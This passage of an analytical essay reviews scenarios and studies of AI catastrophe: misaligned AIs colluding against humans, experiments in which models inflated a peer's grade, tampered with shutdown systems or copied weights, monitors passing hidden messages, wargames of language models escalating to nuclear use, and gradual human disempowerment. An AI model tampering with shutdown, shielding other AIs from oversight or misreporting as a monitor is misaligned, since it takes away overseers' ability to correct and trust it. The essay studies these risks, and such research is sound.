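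The forecaster Tom Davidson thinks such sabotage would be harder to hide. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI's list left out an excellent idea, its developers would have evidence against it and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant. He compares them to members of the public who want OpenAI to limit its own power but can't agree on whether its failure to do so proves bad intentions. He accepts that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and wanted strong defences.

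Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, points out in the same discussion that the AIs would also have to stop people from learning how they check each other's alignment. He thinks superintelligent AIs could probably do this, but that the need for secrecy might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat more capable than people. In the scenario's race ending, this earlier stage seems the most hopeful for people, because the AIs need to understand alignment well enough to make a deal but can't yet be sure of hiding what they know.

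Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular plan of attack, but he thinks it would probably lose if it were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expects aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that. Davidson replies that a six-month delay matters less if an AI needs years to build the factories and robots for a takeover.

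The size of the lead depends on how AI improves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explains that if rival AIs all grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their abilities stays the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, a small lead widens. Suppose one AI starts 10% ahead of another. If both double in ability every year, the first will still be 10% ahead after ten years. If each AI's growth rate instead rises in proportion to its ability, then by the time the second AI is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the first will be eleven times as capable as the second. A sudden breakthrough could widen the lead even faster.

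Buterin concludes that trying to build one dominant, aligned AI could make people less safe, because nothing could restrain it if the alignment failed. He wants instead to spread powerful AI widely enough to preserve a balance of power and make the world harder to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that building one such AI shouldn't be the only plan, but he thinks the best strategy is to ensure that the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned, since a balance of power among misaligned AIs could end with them making a deal against humans.

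Kokotajlo's reply is strong if, as in the race ending, all the leading AIs are misaligned and people trust them. Buterin's argument is more persuasive if people install good defences before AIs become that powerful, or if at least one leading AI sides with humans. Kokotajlo also concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick extermination in *AI 2027*.

### Experiments on whether models protect one another

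An AI can act as a check on another only if it is willing to report the other's failures or help shut it down, and current models often are not. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, told eight leading models about their past dealings with another AI, then gave them tasks that would lead to its shutdown. In one task, the model had to grade the other AI's work, which the researchers had designed to fail. In another, it had to delete files from a server, including the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up its trained network).

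All eight models sometimes protected the other AI, although nobody had asked them to. Some inflated its grade, disabled the shutdown system or copied its weights to another server. The rates reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the records described the other AI as cooperative, but the models sometimes protected even an uncooperative one. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported that nobody had documented this tendency before.

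Models were also more likely to protect themselves when another AI was present. According to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash tampered with its own shutdown system in 2.3% of runs when alone and in nearly 100% when another AI was present. It wrote in its reasoning that the other AI would lose a collaborator if Gemini were shut down.

The exact figures for Gemini 3 Flash are not very reliable. Potter and colleagues got different results when they later reran the model with the same set-up. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the eight models, also got rates for Gemini 3 Flash that differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. Changes Google made to the model may explain this. The replication's rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the originals, and it confirmed that most models gave more protection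 to AIs with a better record of cooperation.

The replication also tested whether models were loyal to other AIs specifically, by replacing the AI in the records with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This makes an alliance based on a shared identity as AIs seem less likely. It also gives slight reason to hope that a model would hesitate to join a deal against people, although saving a colleague's job is very different from refusing an offer of half the world.

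The models don't seem to have misunderstood their instructions. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its orders in its reasoning and gave a justification. But some models may have recognised the *AI 2027* scenario, if it was in their training data, and imitated one of its characters. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) notes that the fictional company in the original experiment was called OpenBrain, the same name as in *AI 2027*.

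None of these experiments tested a deal like the one in *AI 2027*, in which AIs with conflicting long-term goals bargain over what to take from people. Sympathy between the AIs would be neither necessary nor sufficient for such a deal. The experiments are more relevant to current safety measures, because companies already use AI models to monitor other models. A monitor that inflates another AI's grade makes people less safe, whatever the reason. A monitor could also collude by passing hidden messages, as GPT-4 sometimes did in the test that Hammond and colleagues describe.

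### Whether people could make a better offer

People might try to break up an alliance of AIs by offering one of them more. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagines three misaligned AIs that would otherwise share the universe equally. People could offer one of them 80% of it for help defeating the other two. If the AI expected to get nothing if people broke their promise, the offer would beat a one-third share as long as it thought they were more than about 42% likely to keep it.

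Lukas Finnveden doubts that humanity could credibly offer so much. Thane Ruthenis raises the more serious objection that people could not hold a superintelligent ally to the deal. Once it had defeated its rivals, it could take the remaining 20% too. People could demand tools for verifying its intentions, but the AI would have to supply them and could rig them. The countries that host Agent-4 in the 2026 scenario have the same problem. They gain a powerful ally against America, but it betrays them as soon as it gets a better offer.

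People are in a much better position to bargain while they can still understand and switch off the AIs. In the race ending, China offers America unprecedented concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause in AI development, but America refuses because it is winning. A month later, people have probably lost their last realistic chance of staying in control.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to make such a deal much earlier by agreeing to a verified slowdown. Several companies in different countries would develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This could give people time to test each new system before relying on it to check the next. It might also keep several developers close to the lead, making it harder for one AI to dominate the others.

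Buterin also favours slowing down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware. He expects the main danger to come from military projects and warns that armed forces will press for exemptions. If they succeeded, the treaty would restrain commercial AI while the systems most closely connected to weapons kept advancing.

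## War between states that rely on AI

An AI that faithfully serves one government can help it fight another. In that case, the governments have divergent values, and every AI may work as intended. Such a war could become catastrophic if automated forces escalated a clash faster than leaders could stop it. A state might also start a war deliberately because it feared what a rival could do with future AI.

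### Forces that answer each other automatically

Leaders in a crisis usually have some time to think. The recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis run to 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Automated forces could take that time away. Suppose each side's drones answer any attack within a minute, and each reply is 20% stronger than the attack before it. After ten minutes the fighting is about six times as intense as at the start. After an hour it would be more than 50,000 times as intense, if neither side had run out of weapons. If each reply were 20% weaker instead, the clash would shrink to about a tenth of its original size in ten minutes without anyone intervening.

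One of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios follows the first course. Automation lets countries mine, farm and manufacture for themselves, so they trade less and begin to see one another as expendable. Governments replace soldiers with drones, which they promote as a way to reduce casualties. People cannot direct tens of millions of drones, so AI takes over almost all command. Leaders program the fleets with "red lines", boundaries that trigger an attack when an opponent crosses them, and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. One violation provokes an excessive counterattack, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side. Stopping the machines is difficult, and leaders who try look weak to their own voters. The drones keep fighting while populations die, and the conflict grows into a world war that kills almost everyone.

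The early steps are the most believable. A red line that nobody can withdraw works like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, so leaders have a reason to want one. But it deters only an opponent who knows where it is, and a line that moves during negotiations is easy to cross by mistake. Both governments might be safer if their drones had to wait an hour before a second strike, but each could fear that the other would use the hour to win.

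The ending needs more explanation. Critch and Tsimerman don't say why drone fleets built to guard borders would kill whole populations, or how they would get fuel and spare parts as the countries operating them collapsed.

### Companies that fight governments

Companies could also be parties to such a war. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies own fleets of robots that can mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. Governments feel threatened, but most legislatures cannot agree on how to regulate the companies. The companies' employees come to see their employer as their protector. Those who still support the government resign, so the remaining staff are increasingly hostile to it.

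Then spy drones from an authoritarian country enter one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities abroad. When its own government sends police, the executives secretly launch a cyberattack on that government, hoping to distract it and turn its anger against the foreign country. Investigators trace the attack to the company, and the army moves in. Robotics companies elsewhere fear the same will happen to them, and civil wars break out in many countries. One company has secretly developed a biological weapon and a vaccine for its own staff. It releases the weapon and tries to trade the vaccine for its safety, but this fails and most people die.

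The robots never rebel in this story, but they make the war possible because a company that owns them no longer depends on workers or soldiers who could refuse to take part. The least plausible step is the release of the weapon, because executives who wanted to survive would have had more to bargain with before the release than after it, when they had given every government a reason to destroy them.

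### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

A state that expects to lose power may prefer to fight early, as in the bargaining model of war between AI and humanity. AI could cause an unusually large shift in power between states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the fear that the United States will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper's term for using this advantage to end another country's existence is "trampling".

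They doubt that such an advantage is possible, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. But whether a rival attacks depends on what its leaders believe is possible. Private ownership of AI might not reassure them. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

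In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that raced to superintelligence would expect its rivals to disrupt the project, covertly at first and if necessary by damaging its data centres. If sabotage reliably worked, states would gain nothing by racing, so none would try and their rivals would not need to attack.

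The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that this form of deterrence depends on there being some level of AI progress that rivals can detect and stop before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detection is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge.

An example shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. Spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it was and 20% of the time if it wasn't:

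chance that an alarm is correct = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong two times out of three, and each attack might start a war. If it waited until it was certain, it might act too late. Better spying would help, but spies might find little evidence of a breakthrough in software.

Critics also dispute whether the threat is legitimate. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues call it "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. Even if this is right about who would be to blame, we still wouldn't know how a nuclear-armed country would respond to an attack on its data centres.

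*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for making AI projects harder to disrupt. A project that can survive sabotage is a less tempting target. But the same resilience would weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because that form of deterrence depends on states being able to stop each other's projects. A rival that was frightened enough might turn to a larger attack.

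Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Leaders' expectations may matter more than the technology. According to RAND research quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive war is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first.

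### How a leading state could show restraint

The leading state could try to convince its rivals that it would not use its lead against them. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might do this, and argue that reassuring rivals would also benefit the United States, since a preventive war would be extremely damaging to it even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

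A public promise by America not to dominate its rivals would do little to reassure them. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 units from dominating them and lose only 10 from the damage to America's reputation. That government would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. Rivals would therefore learn little from the promise unless the loss from breaking it exceeded 100. Voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, especially if their country benefited, and other states might be too weak by then to do so.

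Even a sincere promise might not last, because the government could lose an election or its members could become more ambitious once dominance was within reach. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling difficult or impossible whatever a later government wanted. One of their more immediate options is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI systems behave. A rival would still need a way to check that the government was using those systems and hadn't secretly retrained them.

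The task becomes easier if rivals are unsure what AI can do. Suppose a country would lose 100 if trampled, and a preventive war would cost it 20 but would certainly stop the danger. It should attack if:

chance that America gains the advantage × chance that America would use it > 0.2

If the country is certain that America will gain the advantage, America must persuade it that the chance of trampling is below 20%. If the country sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that America would gain it, the country should hold back unless it puts the chance of trampling above 80%. The reassurance also might not have to last forever, since rivals may expect to catch up.

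### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested how AI might behave in an international crisis by having language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

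All five models escalated at first and built up their armed forces, even when the scenario began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched nuclear attacks in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, did so in about 7% of its actions and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

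Payne tested newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from what it had announced. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached or exceeded a given level.

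| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Payne ranks a threat of strategic strikes above tactical use, so a game could in principle count towards that figure without anyone firing a nuclear weapon.

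Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and never used any of them. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom reached the level of tactical nuclear use and lost every game against another model. When a scenario set a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought it dangerously passive. However, each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

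Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this had happened. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini started an all-out war deliberately. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the 46 accidents count towards the models' reported behaviour. This is a fair criticism of using the rates to measure what the models chose. But real crises involve accidents too, and the models had already escalated so far that one more step led to all-out war.

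### What the games measure

Later experiments produced very different rates of nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models in expert-written scenarios where the models advised real countries. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Recommendations to use or threaten to use them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

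Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, instead asked nine models to choose the last move of a fictional contest. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in every run in English, even when its side was already winning. The same model almost never recommended nuclear use in tests by Jensen and colleagues. In Touchent's game, a launch guaranteed victory, the enemy could not retaliate, and the instructions told the model to win but did not mention civilians.

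Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. In Touchent's scenario where a launch was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Asking the model to think about de-escalation lowered its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random lowered the score by up to 48%.

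League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goal given to the players causes much of the escalation. Their AI players twice resolved a border crisis peacefully, but the game turned nuclear when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran only a few games, and their players could invent moves instead of choosing from a list. That freedom might also explain why the earlier games stayed peaceful. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the training texts are a likely cause of escalation, because writing on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat.

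If League and Dawson are right, the earlier results are weaker evidence about the models' own inclinations, but the danger in a real crisis may be no smaller. A government would probably tell its AI what it wanted to achieve, as Rivera and colleagues expect, and in a territorial dispute its goal could well be to settle the matter on its own terms.

These experiments can't be used to estimate how likely a nuclear war is. Panda and Reddie argue that games between AIs provide evidence about AIs, not about the people who would still control a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. But they did find that the models' advice was inconsistent. When they asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.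 A leader who asked only once wouldn't know that the advice could change this much.

### Who controls nuclear launch

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two are Israel and North Korea. Other countries may have no way to check whether the seven follow their stated policies.

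States might also be tempted to reduce human control. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when it is backed by an automated system, because people have less power to stop it. The Soviet "Dead Hand" was based on similar reasoning.

A person can also make the final decision while relying on AI for nearly everything that leads up to it. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders who come to depend on an AI's advice may follow it with little thought, which would in effect leave the AI in charge. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that xAI had agreed to let the US military use its Grok model in classified systems, though that doesn't mean Grok advises on nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nobody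 yet has a way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Why aligned AI could still fight

Solving alignment would prevent some of these disasters. The same work on arms control describes a 2025 experiment in which models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. An aligned model would not do that. It would also give leaders honest advice and could warn them that a red line was likely to start a war nobody wanted.

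But an obedient system would carry out a strike that its supervisor did order. If leaders had decided that deterrence required an immediate response, the system would strike at once, even if a short pause would have saved both countries. Alignment could also make preventive war more tempting. A government that cannot control its AI may gain little from building it, but one with a perfectly obedient AI has a much better weapon, so its rivals have more to fear.

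Developers could train military AI to refuse certain orders, such as to destroy a city, but governments at war might not accept that. Two rival governments could both be safer if their systems refused such orders, but each would have to trust the other not to retrain its system in secret.

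## How competition among AI systems could ruin humanity without a war

Competition could ruin people even if nobody attacked them. Companies, governments and households might each replace people with AI for ordinary reasons, until nothing important depended on people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, in a 2025 paper of that name. They argue that even slow improvements in AI would put people at risk, without any coordinated bid for power, because machines would outcompete people as workers, decision-makers, artists and companions. A central step in their argument, according to Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), is that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation would end that reliance.

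A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. If AI companies paid the taxes and robots did the fighting, the government could neglect its citizens without becoming poorer or weaker. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Many are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. So a government that no longer needs its people loses one reason to treat them well, but it may have others.

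### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives an early version of the argument. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to learn by trial and error how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of goals, because it can search a huge number of strategies for reaching a measurable one.

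In Christiano's story, police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and eventually the AI does this by hiding failures and intimidating citizens. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers only persuade them that it is working. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the fixes become too complicated for people, so AI takes over making them, again by aiming at something measurable. People do get richer for a time, so they may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

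Christiano calls this going out with a whimper. People survive, but they lose any real ability to steer society. In the essay's second scenario, going out with a bang, training might produce systems that seek influence and, like the hostile AIs in Karnofsky's argument, behave well until they have a chance to win. That chance comes when a war, natural disaster or cyberattack leaves society unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. Both scenarios assume that developers have failed to build AI that tries to do what people want. One commenter objects that the essay makes its scenarios sound too peaceful, because by then every effective army would consist of robots, and people who resisted would lose.

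### Companies that replace their managers

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, considers competition between companies that use AI. In the main story, companies start selling software that can do most of a manager's job, including settling quarrels between staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, and soon they need no suppliers outside the group. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all their workers, who leave with generous payments.

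The firms sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the firms harm consumers. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and even the firms' own boards can't tell whether they still serve humanity. By the time people are sure that they don't, the firms are too well defended and too necessary to daily life for anyone to stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

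Critch tells the story in three ways. In the first, managers lose their jobs before engineers, and in the second, after them. In the third, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the others relax their rules or fall behind. All three end the same way, and Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front, even if one wanders off for a minute. If the comparison is right, shutting down one dangerous company would achieve little unless people also reduced the pressure to compete, because another company would take its place.

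The story is vague about why AI managers would carry on while their own shareholders ran out of water. A firm can compete hard and still spend its profits on what its owners want, and a manager that served them would presumably warn them. Critch describes the firms' true objectives as opaque products of early training, so the firms may be misaligned. Competition could also make a small misalignment worse. Suppose each board used to review its AI manager's decisions every week, but stops because the reviews slow the company down. Every board might prefer a rule that forced all of them to keep the reviews, because a company that kept them alone would fall behind its competitors.

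### From customer service to starvation

Critch and Tsimerman describe a version that is lethal even though nobody sets out to kill anyone. Language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and from 2027 humanoid robots help with laundry, accounts and deliveries. The robots are patient and keep secrets, so many people come to see them as friends, and more and more countries give some of them legal rights. AI systems also advise politicians, who practically promise to approve whatever the systems recommend. The economy improves, many people benefit, and some countries let AI systems run for office.

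In one scenario, robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and take over almost all the remaining jobs. They soon buy most of the world's goods too, and people become a minority of customers and then of voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels is more profitable than farming it. Pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. People protest, but they have no power left, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the world giving up farming.

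People might well choose the early steps, since each brings an obvious benefit. The later steps are harder to believe. Governments would have to give the vote to enough robots to outvote people. The robots would then have to let people starve, even though they began as good listeners and pledged their earnings to charity. A country that let only humans vote could stop the process there, unless competition with other countries forced it to let robots vote too.

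### A job that doesn't pay for food

Economists have a standard reply to the claim that AI will make human work worthless. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024, explains it with comparative advantage. Suppose some computing power can produce $1,000 of value if an AI uses it to see a patient, or $2,000 if the AI uses it for electrical engineering, while an appointment with a human doctor produces $200.

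AI sees the patient: $1,000

AI does engineering and a human sees the patient: $2,000 + $200 = $2,200

It pays to employ the human doctor even though the AI is five times better at the job. Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for computing. As long as the amount of AI is limited, people will have something useful to do.

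But the principle of comparative advantage doesn't determine how much people will earn. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks at a fraction of their present wages. They could also be priced out of food if land earns more by powering machines than by growing crops. Suppose a hectare can feed five people for a year, who together do work worth $100,000, while solar panels on the same land could power machines that do work worth $300,000.

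most that the people can pay for the land's crop: 5 × $20,000 = $100,000

most that the machines' owner can pay for the land: $300,000

All five people have jobs, and the machines' owner may gladly employ them. But if we ignore other costs, a year's food for one person would have to sell for $60,000 before farming paid as well as solar panels. Each of them earns a third of that, so they would go hungry even if their wages doubled.

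Smith accepts that this could happen. Horses could still pull things after motor vehicles appeared, but people had better uses for the land under the stables and the time that horses took up. Markets have also moved resources away from hungry people. Smith notes that growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. When he republished the essay in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger was AI taking too much land and energy, and he favoured laws to limit what data centres use. He thinks such laws might be unnecessary, because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years and this could hold AI back before energy does.

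In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live on within the next 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. In his model, a worker's wage approaches the value of what the computing power needed to replace them could produce elsewhere. Workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero, but their average wage stays higher than it was before AGI. However, the model leaves out the competition for land that makes food unaffordable in the example, because its long-run output depends only on computing power and labour.

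### Whether a partnership could last

Mohseni asks whether people and AI could remain partners, each better off than they would be without the other, and responds to several people who hope so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks that people will keep an advantage over AI because they care about other people. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people keep their bargaining power as long as they are indispensable to production. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subservient because people set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a law everyone accepts could let people live on income from their property.

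In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to keep its own production going or to avoid harm. People can therefore be as well off as before AI only if:

share of resources people need < share of AI's output that depends on people + damage people can do, as a share of that output

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before. An AI that would lose 40% of its output without people can give them that quarter and still come out ahead. An AI that would lose only 10% would be worse off giving them that much, unless people could also destroy at least another 15%. Even then, the AI would be better off if people didn't exist, because it would be giving them more than their work adds in order to prevent the damage. And if the AI's potential output grew tenfold while the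 damage people could do stayed the same, damage that had equaled 20% of its output would equal only 2%.

People also aren't guaranteed a good deal just because an AI needs them. An AI with a very strong bargaining position would pay them only enough to keep them working, which could leave them worse off than before AI. If several groups could provide the same help, they would undercut one another. Control over scarce chips might therefore protect the small group that has it, but not everyone else.

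Once AI doesn't need people at all and has nothing to fear from them, they depend on how much it cares about them. Mohseni derives a minimum for the weight it must give to human welfare, with the rest going to its own goal:

minimum weight = κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*)

Here κ is how much of its own goal the AI achieves per unit of resources, *x* is the share people need, and *b* is human welfare before AI. In the example, *x* is 0.25 and *b* is about 0.63. The minimum is 28% if κ is 1, 80% if κ is 10 and 98% if κ is 100. Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units of measurement. The rise towards 100% also assumes that no amount of resources would satisfy the AI. If resources became more productive for people as quickly as for AI, people would need a smaller share and the minimum would stay at 28%.

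Even if AIs start out caring enough about people, competition could remove that care unless something holds the uncaring AIs back, as Miller and colleagues also warn. Suppose a caring AI leaves people 25% of its resources and an uncaring one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and confiscate 40% of their resources, the uncaring AIs lose only 20% on average and outgrow the caring ones. If monitors catch 80%, the average loss is 32% and the uncaring AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, and the uncaring ones never report each other, even monitoring that would otherwise catch 80% works only while fewer than about 22% of the AIs are uncaring.

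Mohseni assumes that AI needs people less as it becomes more capable. If new kinds of work for people kept appearing, the partnership between people and AI could last. Some partnerships in nature last even though the partners are very unequal, such as the one between our cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. But Mohseni points to a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform an essential function they had provided.

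Barnett has also argued that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. This seems unlikely if the AI's goals are insatiable, since it could always use more land and energy.

### Owning, voting and making laws

People can also live on income from capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages will disappear but calls the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing, because some people will still own capital that brings in a significant income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off for similar reasons, though they were writing for a company whose business is automation. If the five people in the farmland example owned their hectare, they could lease it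 out for $300,000, or $60,000 each. That would be enough to buy food at the higher price, and they would still have their wages.

Most people don't own that much, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself says that only a small fraction of humanity would own these assets. Everyone else would need a share of the income through taxes, welfare or charity. A government could instead reserve enough farmland to feed everyone. In the example, each reserved hectare would reduce output by $200,000, which a very rich society could probably afford. But a country that did this would grow a little more slowly than one that didn't, so a government that feared its neighbours might hesitate.

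Voters could demand such measures, and Smith expects most governments to limit AI's use of energy if lives are at stake. But voters would need accurate information, which AI no longer provides in Christiano's story. Owners and politicians also have selfish reasons to keep control, so they would probably insist on AI that told them the truth. This is a good reason to doubt that all of humanity would gradually lose power without noticing. It is less reassuring for people who own nothing and whose votes no longer matter, because a few people could stay in charge while the rest lost all influence.

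Mohseni argues that if AI enforces the law, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them, and if AI is only a tool, it depends on whether its owners do. The trading rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would stop protecting people once AI gained nothing from trading with them, so Mohseni recommends binding AI to future terms now, while people could still halt its development.

These replies are strong if AI does what its owners want, because feeding everyone would take a small part of an enormous economy and only a modest number of powerful people would have to insist on it. They are much weaker if the AI running the economy is misaligned, because it could evade the taxes and ignore the laws.

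### A collapse made of smaller failures

In all these stories, the machine economy thrives while people lose their place in it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual route, an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until something sets off a collapse from which it never recovers. The paper distinguishes this from a decisive catastrophe, which is a single abrupt event such as a superintelligence seizing control.

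Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because few people trust what they hear, governments struggle to organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

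One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but it gives little reason to think the world couldn't recover, since most economies did.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats an accumulative collapse and a gradual takeover by well-behaved AI as separate risks, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the other. Each may even make the other less likely. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both assume that AI progress continues without interruption. But blackouts, market crashes and wars would probably halt work on AI and might give people time to regain control.

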